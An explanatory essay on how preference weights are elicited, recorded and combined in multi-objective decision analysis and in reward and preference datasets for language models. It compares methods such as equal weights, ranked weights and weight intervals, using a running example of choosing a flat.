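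Models with personal weights can tell the two apart. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a model that learns a small set of reward functions shared by everyone and gives each annotator their own weights on them. Ana's weights would favour information, and Ben's would favour sympathy. Such a model needs several labels from each person. Halpern and colleagues explain that with one comparison per person, a population of indifferent people looks the same as one split between strong opposing views. They report that two comparisons per person can be enough to distinguish these populations, under some assumptions about the form of people's preferences. But more labels won't make an unstable annotator's next choice predictable, and someone must still decide whose weights the chatbot should follow.

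If nobody recorded who gave each label, the developer can at least look for disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model that gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of a single one. The range is wide when labels conflict, and a cautious developer can compare answers by the low ends of their ranges. Doing so on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data reduced the share of trick prompts for which the model preferred the harmful answer from 25% to 13%, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The developer can't tell from a wide range whether annotators were careless or wanted different things.

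None of these methods would correct for the effect of the red figures. A personal model would record that our flat-hunter will pay £6 for each minute cut from the commute, and would rate them as a reliable annotator. The developer could detect this effect by printing the commuting times in red for a random half of the questions and comparing the two sets of weights. They would then have to decide which set, if either, to believe.

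## Why are datasets that record weights costly and hard to trust?

Weight-labelled datasets record, with each example, the weights it is meant to satisfy. They are supposed to remove the need to infer those weights from people's choices.

*Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (Zhu, Dang and Grover, 2023) introduced D4MORL, one of the largest datasets that record weights. It holds 1.8 million recordings of simulated robots. Each recording starts with a weight vector, such as 0.7 for speed and 0.3 for saving energy. It then lists the robot's state, action and reward for each objective at every step, for up to 500 steps.

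Zhu and colleagues trained a model on these recordings to predict the recorded action from the robot's state, the weights and a target for each reward. A user can then enter any weights. When the weights were a separate input, they tended not to affect the model's predictions, so the researchers attached them to all the other inputs. No robot can reach top speed and save the most energy at once, so they also used a regression to convert the user's weights into target rewards that the recorded robots had achieved together.

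### Weights from simulated agents

Zhu and colleagues drew the weights in D4MORL at random instead of collecting them from people. Another team had already trained a collection of agents for each robot, about 70 for one and 2,445 for another, and each agent balanced the objectives differently. For each weight vector, Zhu and colleagues found the agent that fitted it best and recorded what that agent did.

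To find the best fit, they estimated each agent's weights from its results. An agent that earned 3,000 points for speed and 1,000 for saving energy would get weights of 0.75 and 0.25. These estimates can move in the opposite direction from a normal trade-off weight. If an engineer doubles the points for each unit of energy saved, the same behaviour earns 3,000 and 2,000 points, and the estimated energy weight rises to 0.4. A normal trade-off weight would have to fall, because each point now represents half as much energy.

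Treating weights as results probably also explains why Zhu and colleagues call some weights unachievable. One of their robots hops, and earns rewards for running and for jumping. They left out the combination of 100% running and 0% jumping because the robot can't run without leaving the floor. But those weights are still possible as a preference, because someone can care only about running and put up with the jumping, just as a flat-hunter who cares only about rent still has a commute.

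*ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives weights a third meaning, so the same two numbers can describe three different things. It trains language models to balance objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and chooses the training answers by how far each falls short of the best score on each objective.

| Method | Meaning of 0.8 for the first objective and 0.2 for the second |
|---|---|
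| Weighted sum | A point on the first is worth four points on the second |
| D4MORL's matching rule | The agent earns four times as many points on the first as on the second |
| *ParetoHqD* | The answer falls four times as far short on the second as on the first |

Gu and colleagues avoid weighted sums partly because some good compromises never get the highest total. Suppose three answers score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two objectives. The third is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other answer beats it on one objective without being worse on another. But with any weights that sum to 1, the third answer's total is 0.45, and at least one of the other two has a total of 0.5 or more. If a person prefers the third answer, no weights represent that preference, so a dataset has none to record.

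### Behaviour that doesn't fit its weights

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, used D4MORL to train one agent with all the weight on the first objective and another with all the weight on the second. When both learned from the whole dataset, including behaviour meant for other weights, their results were very similar, and both did worse than the agents in the recordings.

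The training method caused this by penalising actions that differ from the recorded ones, a common precaution when an agent can't safely experiment. An agent meant only to go fast therefore also learned to imitate robots that were saving energy. Performance gradually improved as Lin and colleagues removed the recordings whose weights were furthest from the target.

Wrong weight labels would cause similar problems, and a filter that relies on those labels wouldn't remove them. Suppose the people in a dataset would pay £4 to save a minute and choose flats accordingly, but write down equal weights, which mean £8 a minute on the original ranges. A model trained on their choices and weights learns to treat equal weights as £4 a minute. A later user who would pay £8 and calculates the weights correctly gets flats too far from work, while a user who makes the same mistake as the people in the dataset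 gets the right ones. If people make different mistakes, the model learns an average that may suit hardly anyone.

Lin and colleagues propose estimating the weights from each recording's results instead of using the recorded weights. Their agents did about as well as models that used the recorded weights, and often better when the recordings contained deliberately clumsy actions. But their formula is essentially the one Zhu and colleagues had used to match agents to weights, so its success on D4MORL doesn't show that it would recover a person's weights.

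The benchmark can also hide a method's failure to use weights at all. Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, tried to reproduce the results of FairDICE, a method that learns weights intended to balance the objectives fairly. They found that a mistake in the published code for these robots made the program imitate every recorded action equally, whatever weights it had learned. The original researchers hadn't noticed because the results still looked competitive.

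Adema and colleagues suspect that agents trained for intermediate weights, such as 0.4 and 0.6 or 0.6 and 0.4, behave so similarly that copying all of them works well. But FairDICE searches for only one compromise. Weights clearly helped when Zhu and colleagues tested whether a model could produce a whole range of trade-offs. They scored each model by how much of the range of possible results its best trade-offs covered. On one running robot, the simpler of their two models scored 5.78 with weights and 4.19 without, compared with 5.79 for the recorded agents.

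### Comparing behaviours under stated weights

*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* proposes a label format that human annotators could, in principle, use. Each label consists of two short clips of behaviour, a weight vector, and a judgement of which clip is better under those weights, with ties allowed.

Suppose an annotator has to compare two flats using weights of 2/3 for rent and 1/3 for the commute. The same weights can favour either flat, depending on the range of rents, as in the example of the letting agent's expensive flats. The annotator therefore needs to know the ranges, and must then score both flats and add up the results. People adjust too little for ranges even when they state their own weights, so they seem unlikely to do better with someone else's.

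If the scores on each objective are known, a computer can apply the given weights and calculate the answer, so an annotator is hardly needed. If the scores aren't known, the annotator has to estimate them while also applying unfamiliar weights, which is hard to do reliably. Even a perfect label would show only that the annotator had followed the weights, not that they agreed with them.

The paper's theory assumes a teacher who can compare any two clips under any weights without contradiction, although the paper acknowledges that some of its assumptions may fail in practice. In the experiments, a program calculates the labels from the true rewards, so the results show that a model can learn from such labels, but not that people can supply them.

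The paper also proves that comparing behaviours on one objective at a time, asking which is faster and then which is safer, is enough to find all the Pareto-optimal ones. This result is more useful for human annotators because the questions are much easier, though the proof still assumes correct answers. The answers identify the worthwhile compromises, but not which one a particular person would choose.

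### How the number of labels grows

If weights go up in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible weight vectors for two objectives, from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Each extra objective multiplies the number. The table assumes 100 comparisons per vector, at about 22 seconds per comparison, the average pace in the study of kidney patients.

| Objectives | Weight vectors | Comparisons | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
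| 2 | 11 | 1,100 | 7 |
| 3 | 66 | 6,600 | 40 |
| 4 | 286 | 28,600 | 175 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 100,100 | 612 |

These figures leave out repeat labels to check consistency and extra labels to make up for noise. They are also probably too low because the people judging kidney patients didn't have to apply a weight vector. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, the program labelled 300 pairs under each of ten weight vectors in every round of feedback. At the pace of the kidney judgments, a person would need 18 hours to produce those 3,000 labels. According to *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), real projects may have fewer than a hundred preference labels in total.

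A model doesn't need examples for every weight vector, because it can generalise between neighbouring ones. Zhu and colleagues tested their models on 501 evenly spaced weightings of two objectives, and the models handled most of them well. But the training weights had to be spread out. In one dataset, all the weights for two objectives lay between about 1/3 and 2/3, and models trained on its clumsier recordings scored about 15% lower than models trained on the full range. The models trained on the narrow range still covered more trade-offs than the recordings did, so they had generalised to some extent. *MODULI* (2024) presents a method designed to generalise better to missing weights.

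Generalising from examples may work less well with people's choices. If agents with middling weights behave almost identically, as Adema and colleagues suspect, it is easy to predict behaviour for middling weights missing from the examples. It would be harder where a small change in the weights greatly changes behaviour. Generalising also doesn't help if the weights in the examples are wrong.

Linear preferences reduce annotators' work much further. Annotators can score each option once on each objective, and a computer can then work out which of two options is better under any weights. With five objectives, ten scores replace 1,001 comparisons of the same pair under different weights. Several datasets for language models use separate scores like these but leave out the weights.

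### Who combines the scores?

In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The final dataset has 21,362 answers, two for each question. At least three people rated each answer, and two more rated it if the first three disagreed strongly about its helpfulness.

Collecting these ratings took a lot of work. Wang and colleagues used about 1,000 annotators, and at least two people reviewed each annotation. The dataset includes only about half of the annotations. If it keeps three people's ratings for each answer, it contains about 64,000 sets of five ratings, so the project must have collected roughly 128,000 sets.

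Agreement on helpfulness, measured by a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.47 in the first batch to 0.79 in the final dataset, while agreement on coherence rose from 0.17 to only 0.43. Clearer instructions probably explain some of the improvement. But the researchers also kept only the three most similar ratings when a sample had five, removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and dropped about 10% of the samples because their helpfulness ratings differed too much. These steps raise agreement among the remaining ratings even if a new annotator would be no more likely to agree. All the annotators lived in the United States, as they had for the first version of the dataset. *HelpSteer* (2023), which describes that version, warns that its ratings probably reflect what Americans consider helpful.

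The annotators supplied scores but not the weights for combining them, so a developer who wants a single reward has to choose the weights. Equal weights would put two-fifths of the total on almost the same quality, because ratings of helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94. An analyst makes a similar mistake by splitting a commute into two attributes. Equal weights would also reward an answer for being longer, whether or not the reader wanted more detail.

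### Scores written by a language model

For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) reduced the labour by having GPT-4 write the scores. The dataset has 255,864 answers, 12 times as many as HelpSteer2. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, producing more than a million scores. But Wang and colleagues point out that the terms of use of many commercial models forbid using their output to develop competing models.

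Cui and colleagues averaged the four scores to get one reward. They therefore weighted the scores equally, and their descriptions of what each score meant set the exchange rates. Other papers have kept the average, including *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025).

Suppose GPT-4 gives one answer 5 for helpfulness and instruction-following but 3 for honesty and truthfulness, and gives another the reverse. Both average 4. *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (2025) uses cut-offs instead of an average. In one test, an answer counts as correct if it scores at least 4 on helpfulness and instruction-following, so only the first passes. In another, it needs 5 on honesty and truthfulness, so only the second does. The researchers' rule decides which answer is acceptable, since GPT-4's scores are the same in both tests. Agnihotri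 (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, similarly trains language models to do as well as possible on one objective while keeping the others above a threshold. This avoids weights, but someone still has to set the threshold.

A developer can avoid choosing a rule by asking the language model for one overall score. UltraFeedback includes such a score, from 1 to 10, and *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) still uses the same prompt. Neither users nor developers can then read the weights implicit in GPT-4's judgement.

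The overall scores also contained an error. In 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, found hundreds of answers with an overall score of 10 beside scathing written critiques from GPT-4. They switched to the average of the four separate ratings. The UltraFeedback team later corrected the scores.

This error may have affected one of Cui and colleagues' results. They trained one reward model on the averaged scores and another on the overall scores, adding the same human-labelled datasets to both. The two models predicted human choices about equally well on three test sets, but on a fourth the model trained on averaged scores did better, by 65.2% to 62.0%. Cui and colleagues suggest that separate scores are more precise, or that GPT-4 was more consistent because it rated four answers at a time. Faulty overall scores could also explain the gap, if the researchers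 trained the model before the correction. The comparison didn't test the average against other weightings, so it doesn't show that equal weights are right.

AI-written labels also contain errors. Liu, Li and colleagues train a reward model on a small number of preference labels, use it to label many new pairs, and keep only the labels it predicts with high confidence. This reduces errors, but the labels that remain are mostly for easy pairs. People still have to judge the close pairs, which reveal the most about someone's weights.

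## How exact do the weights have to be?

Averaging GPT-4's four scores would be a reasonable shortcut if the exact weights rarely changed which option wins, and in many decisions they don't change it.

Suppose our flat-hunter is choosing between a £900 flat 50 minutes from work and a £1,100 flat 15 minutes away. The nearer flat saves 35 minutes for £200, or £5.71 a minute. Anyone who values a minute at less than that should take the cheaper flat. Over the original ranges, that means anyone with a commute weight below 0.42. The flat-hunter's true weight is 0.33, but 0.1 or 0.4 would lead to the same choice. Calling rent and commute "equally important" would reverse it, because equal weights value a minute at £8. That mistake would cost the flat-hunter £60 a month, since the 35 minutes are worth only £140 to them. Someone whose true rate is £5.50 a minute could choose the wrong flat after a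 much smaller error, but would lose only £7.50 a month.

Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, accepts that people's failure to adjust their weights for the range often leaves the decision unchanged. The exceptions tend to involve an important attribute on which the options hardly differ. In Monat's example, a car buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Rescaling stretches this $200 difference from 0 to 10, so the cheapest car beats the most expensive by 7 points to 3, although the expensive one is better on everything else. (Monat gives the expensive car 0.3, but its scores and weights add up to 3.)

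If the buyer adjusts correctly for the ranges, the price weight falls to 0.18 and the expensive car wins by 8.2 to 1.8. If the buyer adjusts only as much as people did with swing weighting in Fischer's experiments, the price weight is 0.51 and the cheapest car still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94.

### Equal weights in prediction

The best-known argument that weights need not be exact comes from research on prediction. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared ways of predicting outcomes, such as students' grades, from numerical information, such as test scores. One was to ask people for their judgement. Another was to use regression to find the best weights for past cases, then apply them to new ones. A third was to rescale the predictors so that they all varied by the same amount, then add them up with equal weights. Dawes and Corrigan also tried 10,000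 random sets of weights for each problem, fixing only whether each predictor raised or lowered the prediction.

The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the outcomes.

| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 graduate students | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
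| Later faculty ratings of 111 graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Equal weights did better than the judges every time, and better than regression for both sets of students. Regression did better than equal weights for the patients, where it had 861 cases to learn 11 weights from. Dawes says regression needs at least 15 to 20 cases per predictor before its weights beat equal ones.

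Equal weights do well because predictions change little when the weights move away from their best values, a property known as a "flat maximum". For example, with two unrelated predictors, a total that counts the first one twice has a correlation of 0.80 with a total that counts the second one twice. The correlation is higher if the predictors tend to rise together, as test scores and grades do, and lower if one tends to fall as the other rises.

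### When the attributes pull against each other

Flats are the less favourable case, because the cheap ones tend to be far away. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argues that most real decisions are like this. An applicant with higher test scores and higher grades is better whatever the weights, so a university needs weights only when one applicant has higher scores and the other has higher grades. So even if two attributes rise together across all the options, they conflict among the Pareto-optimal ones, which are the only ones worth considering.

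Suppose two attributes vary by the same amount, their correlation is ρ, and the first has a true weight of w. The correlation between the true scores and the scores from equal weights is then

√[(1 + ρ) ÷ (2 × (w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)ρ))]

If w is 0.75, this comes to 0.96 when ρ is 0.5, and 0.89 when ρ is 0. When ρ is −0.93, which McClelland considers realistic for Pareto-optimal options, it is only 0.36.

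*Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making* (Stillwell and Edwards, 1979) reports a simulation by David Seaver with 1,000 options and five attributes. The true weights were in the ratio 81:49:25:9:1.

| Weights used | Correlation with true scores, all 1,000 options | The 100 Pareto-optimal options |
|---|---|---|
| Right order, wrong sizes (9, 7, 5, 3, 1) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Equal | 0.75 | 0.51 |
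| Reverse order (1, 9, 25, 49, 81) | 0.16 | −0.27 |

Even a high correlation doesn't guarantee the right choice. In another of Stillwell and Edwards's examples, a buyer has four made-up cars left after removing any that another car beats on every attribute. The scores from equal weights correlate 0.90 with the true scores, but they rank the wrong car first, and the buyer loses 17% of the best car's value.

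McClelland therefore measured how much value people lose by choosing with the wrong weights. Suppose the best options lie along a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The best option is then (0.95, 0.32), which is worth 0.79. A person who uses equal weights chooses (0.71, 0.71), which is worth 0.71, or about 90% of the maximum. A person who swaps the two weights chooses (0.32, 0.95) and gets only 60%. A person who sets the smaller weight anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4 still gets at least 95%. The order of the weights matters much more here than their exact size.

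Dawes and McClelland both discuss a decision about police ammunition in Denver. The police wanted bullets that would stop an attacker, and their critics wanted fewer serious injuries. The two sides couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers Hammond and Adelman gave the two goals equal weight. The city adopted the bullet they found, which was better on both counts than the one in use and therefore an improvement under any weights. Dawes presents the decision as a success.

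However, that doesn't make it the best choice for everyone. McClelland calculates that only three of the 80 bullets could rank first, whatever the weights, and that the middle one of those three ranks first when the weights are equal. Someone who gave stopping power a weight of 0.7 would prefer a different bullet, and would get only 65% as much value from the middle one.

Equal weights can still lead to the right choice when every option is Pareto-optimal, meaning that none is worse than another on everything. Stillwell and Edwards compared seven such plans for desegregating schools in Los Angeles. Some plans ranked differently under equal weights than under the school board members' own weights, but the top plan was the same.

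A system that searches many options will usually end up among the Pareto-optimal ones, where weights matter most. Suppose the letting agent adds a £950 flat 38 minutes from work. It saves 12 minutes over the £900 flat for an extra £50, or £4.17 a minute, so the £900 flat is now best only for commute weights below 0.34, just above our flat-hunter's 0.33. A small error in the weight would now change the choice, but leave them only £2 a month worse off. A large error is more serious, because a system using £8 a minute can search thousands of flats for the one that best fits that wrong price.

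### Asking only for a ranking

If the order of the weights matters most, an analyst could ask for just that. The flat-hunter ranks the improvement in rent first, the commute second and size third. A formula then turns the ranks into weights. The best-known one, the rank-order centroid, gives the attribute ranked i out of N a weight of

(1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/N) ÷ N

For three attributes, the weights are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, the average of all the weights that fit the ranking. The weights that fit form a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so their average is the average of the three corners.

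Other formulas give more even weights. Rank sum gives three ranked attributes 3, 2 and 1 points. Sum reciprocal is a compromise that adds a third of those points (1, ⅔ and ⅓) to the reciprocals of the ranks (1, ½ and ⅓). With either formula, the analyst then divides each attribute's points by the total to get its weight.

| Formula | Rent | Commute | Size | Implied price of a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
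| Rank-order centroid | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 | £3.64 |
| Sum reciprocal | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.17 | £4.67 |
| Rank sum | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | £5.33 |
| Equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | £8.00 |

All three ranking formulas price a minute below £5.71, so they correctly rank the £900 flat above the £1,100 one. But they would give the same weights to someone who ranked the attributes in the same order and would pay £7 a minute. Riabacke and colleagues point out that a ranking leaves out what people know about which differences in importance are large and which are small. The result also depends on how many attributes are on the list. If size is dropped, the rank-order centroid gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the price of a minute falls to £2.67.

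Danielson and Ekenberg (2017), in *Trade-Offs for Ordinal Ranking Methods in Multi-criteria Decisions*, simulated how often such formulas pick the option that is best under a person's true weights. They drew the true weights in two ways. The first method made every set of weights that adds up to 1 equally likely. In the second, they drew a random number for each attribute and divided each number by the total, which makes the weights more even than in the first.

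| True weights | Attributes | Options | Equal weights | Rank-order centroid | Sum reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First way | 3 | 3 | 73% | 90% | 89% |
| First way | 3 | 15 | 57% | 79% | 77% |
| First way | 12 | 12 | 46% | 83% | 80% |
| Second way | 3 | 3 | 78% | 87% | 89% |
| Second way | 3 | 15 | 66% | 78% | 81% |
| Second way | 12 | 12 | 59% | 73% | 82% |

Ranked weights beat equal weights throughout, but the best ranking formula depends on how the researchers drew the weights. The rank-order centroid has an advantage in the first test because it is the average of the weights drawn there. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* also found it the most accurate of three ranking formulas.

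The results are different for real weights. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* (Burk and Nehring, 2023) compared eight formulas with a large collection of weights that analysts had obtained from people. Sum reciprocal came closest on average, and the rank-order centroid did relatively poorly. But if people state weights that are more equal than their true ones, as Rezaei's experiment suggests, this comparison favours formulas whose weights are also too equal.

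Asking for numbers can still be worth the effort. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* (1998) simulated people whose stated ratios between weights were right on average but contained random errors. Using these ratios led to better decisions than using rankings when the errors were small or moderate, and to equally good decisions when the errors were large. Both methods led to substantially better decisions than equal weights in every case. The simulations left out systematic errors, such as ignoring an attribute's range.

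A ranking of attributes still depends on the range each one covers, so the analyst has to ask people to rank the improvements from each attribute's worst level to its best, as in swing weighting, rather than the attribute names alone.

### Giving a range instead of a number

Someone who can't decide whether the commute deserves 50 points or 60 could give an interval. Riabacke and colleagues describe a version of swing weighting in which the person gives one attribute a fixed number of points and each of the others a minimum and a maximum. This takes at least 2(N − 1) judgements for N attributes, or four for the three attributes of the flats.

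Suppose our flat-hunter gives rent 100 points and the commute 40 to 70. A minute is then worth between £3.20 and £5.60. The £900 flat beats the £1,100 one at both ends of that range, so the analyst doesn't need a more exact weight. If the upper limit were 80 points, or £6.40 a minute, the analyst couldn't tell which flat was better. The analyst would then only need to ask whether the flat-hunter would pay £200 a month to save 35 minutes.

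With more attributes, the intervals define a region of possible weights. The analyst only has to check the region's corners, because if one option has a higher weighted sum than another at every corner, it also has a higher sum everywhere else in the region. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021) uses this approach in a case study of an invasive species. Swing weighting would have asked the expert about unnatural situations in which every attribute but one is at its worst, so the researchers used a more general method that allows comparisons closer to the expert's experience.

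The case study shows the method is workable, but not that people's intervals contain their true weights. If the rents go up to £1,600 and the flat-hunter again says 40 to 70 points, the interval becomes £6.40 to £11.20 a minute. Their true rate of £4 is outside it, and every corner gives a misleading answer. Intervals allow for uncertainty that people know they have, so they don't protect against unnoticed bias.

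### Choosing from the outcomes on offer

A third possibility is to skip the weights. The analyst removes every option that another option beats on all criteria, then lets the person choose from the rest. The person can then pick a Pareto-optimal option that no weighted sum would select. This is practical for choosing among a few flats, or for a robot whose designer can show the user several combinations of speed and safety. It is much less practical for a system that has to make thousands of choices, because one choice reveals only a range of possible exchange rates.

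How the analyst presents the options can also affect the choice. Sun and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment in which Buchanan and Corner compared two computer methods for choosing a production schedule. With one method, people started from a given schedule and repeatedly chose a direction in which to improve it. With the other, they explored the possible schedules freely. The starting point significantly affected the final choice only with the first method. This supports letting people explore freely, though doing so wouldn't necessarily prevent other effects, such as those of decoys. People also give the most important attribute more weight when they choose than when they fill in a trade-off, and nobody has shown that the choice is the better guide to what they want.

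### What a dataset could record

A dataset builder could apply these ideas by storing more than one number for each weight. The builder should first add the ranges people saw when they answered, because without them nobody can convert the weights into exchange rates or recalculate them for new options. Monat suggests fixing the ranges at the worst and best levels the person can imagine from experience, instead of basing them on the options at hand. For example, if the range for rent were always £500 to £2,500, the weights wouldn't need to change whenever the agent added a flat. People would still need to keep those ranges in mind.

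Asking each person twice would help to separate inconsistency from disagreement between people. Stillwell and Edwards describe a study in which ten specialists weighted seven attributes of nuclear waste sites twice. Two sets of weights from the same person had an average correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.39 for sets from different people. If each specialist had answered only once, the disagreement could have looked like carelessness. However, the specialists may have remembered their first answers, so a dataset should also record how much time passed between the two answers.

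Confidence ratings would be useful because people change their minds more often about slight preferences than strong ones, as they did when asked to repeat comparisons after three days. A developer who recorded both confidence and answers to repeated comparisons could estimate a separate flip rate for each level of confidence, instead of assuming one rate for every label.

Finally, a form should let people answer "cannot say" as well as "equally good". If our flat-hunter says the £900 and £1,100 flats are equally good, that implies a minute is worth £5.71 to them. If they say they can't tell, they may have only a rough idea of what a minute is worth, or none at all. A developer who records both answers as a tie will train the model on the £5.71 figure even when the flat-hunter's answer didn't imply it.
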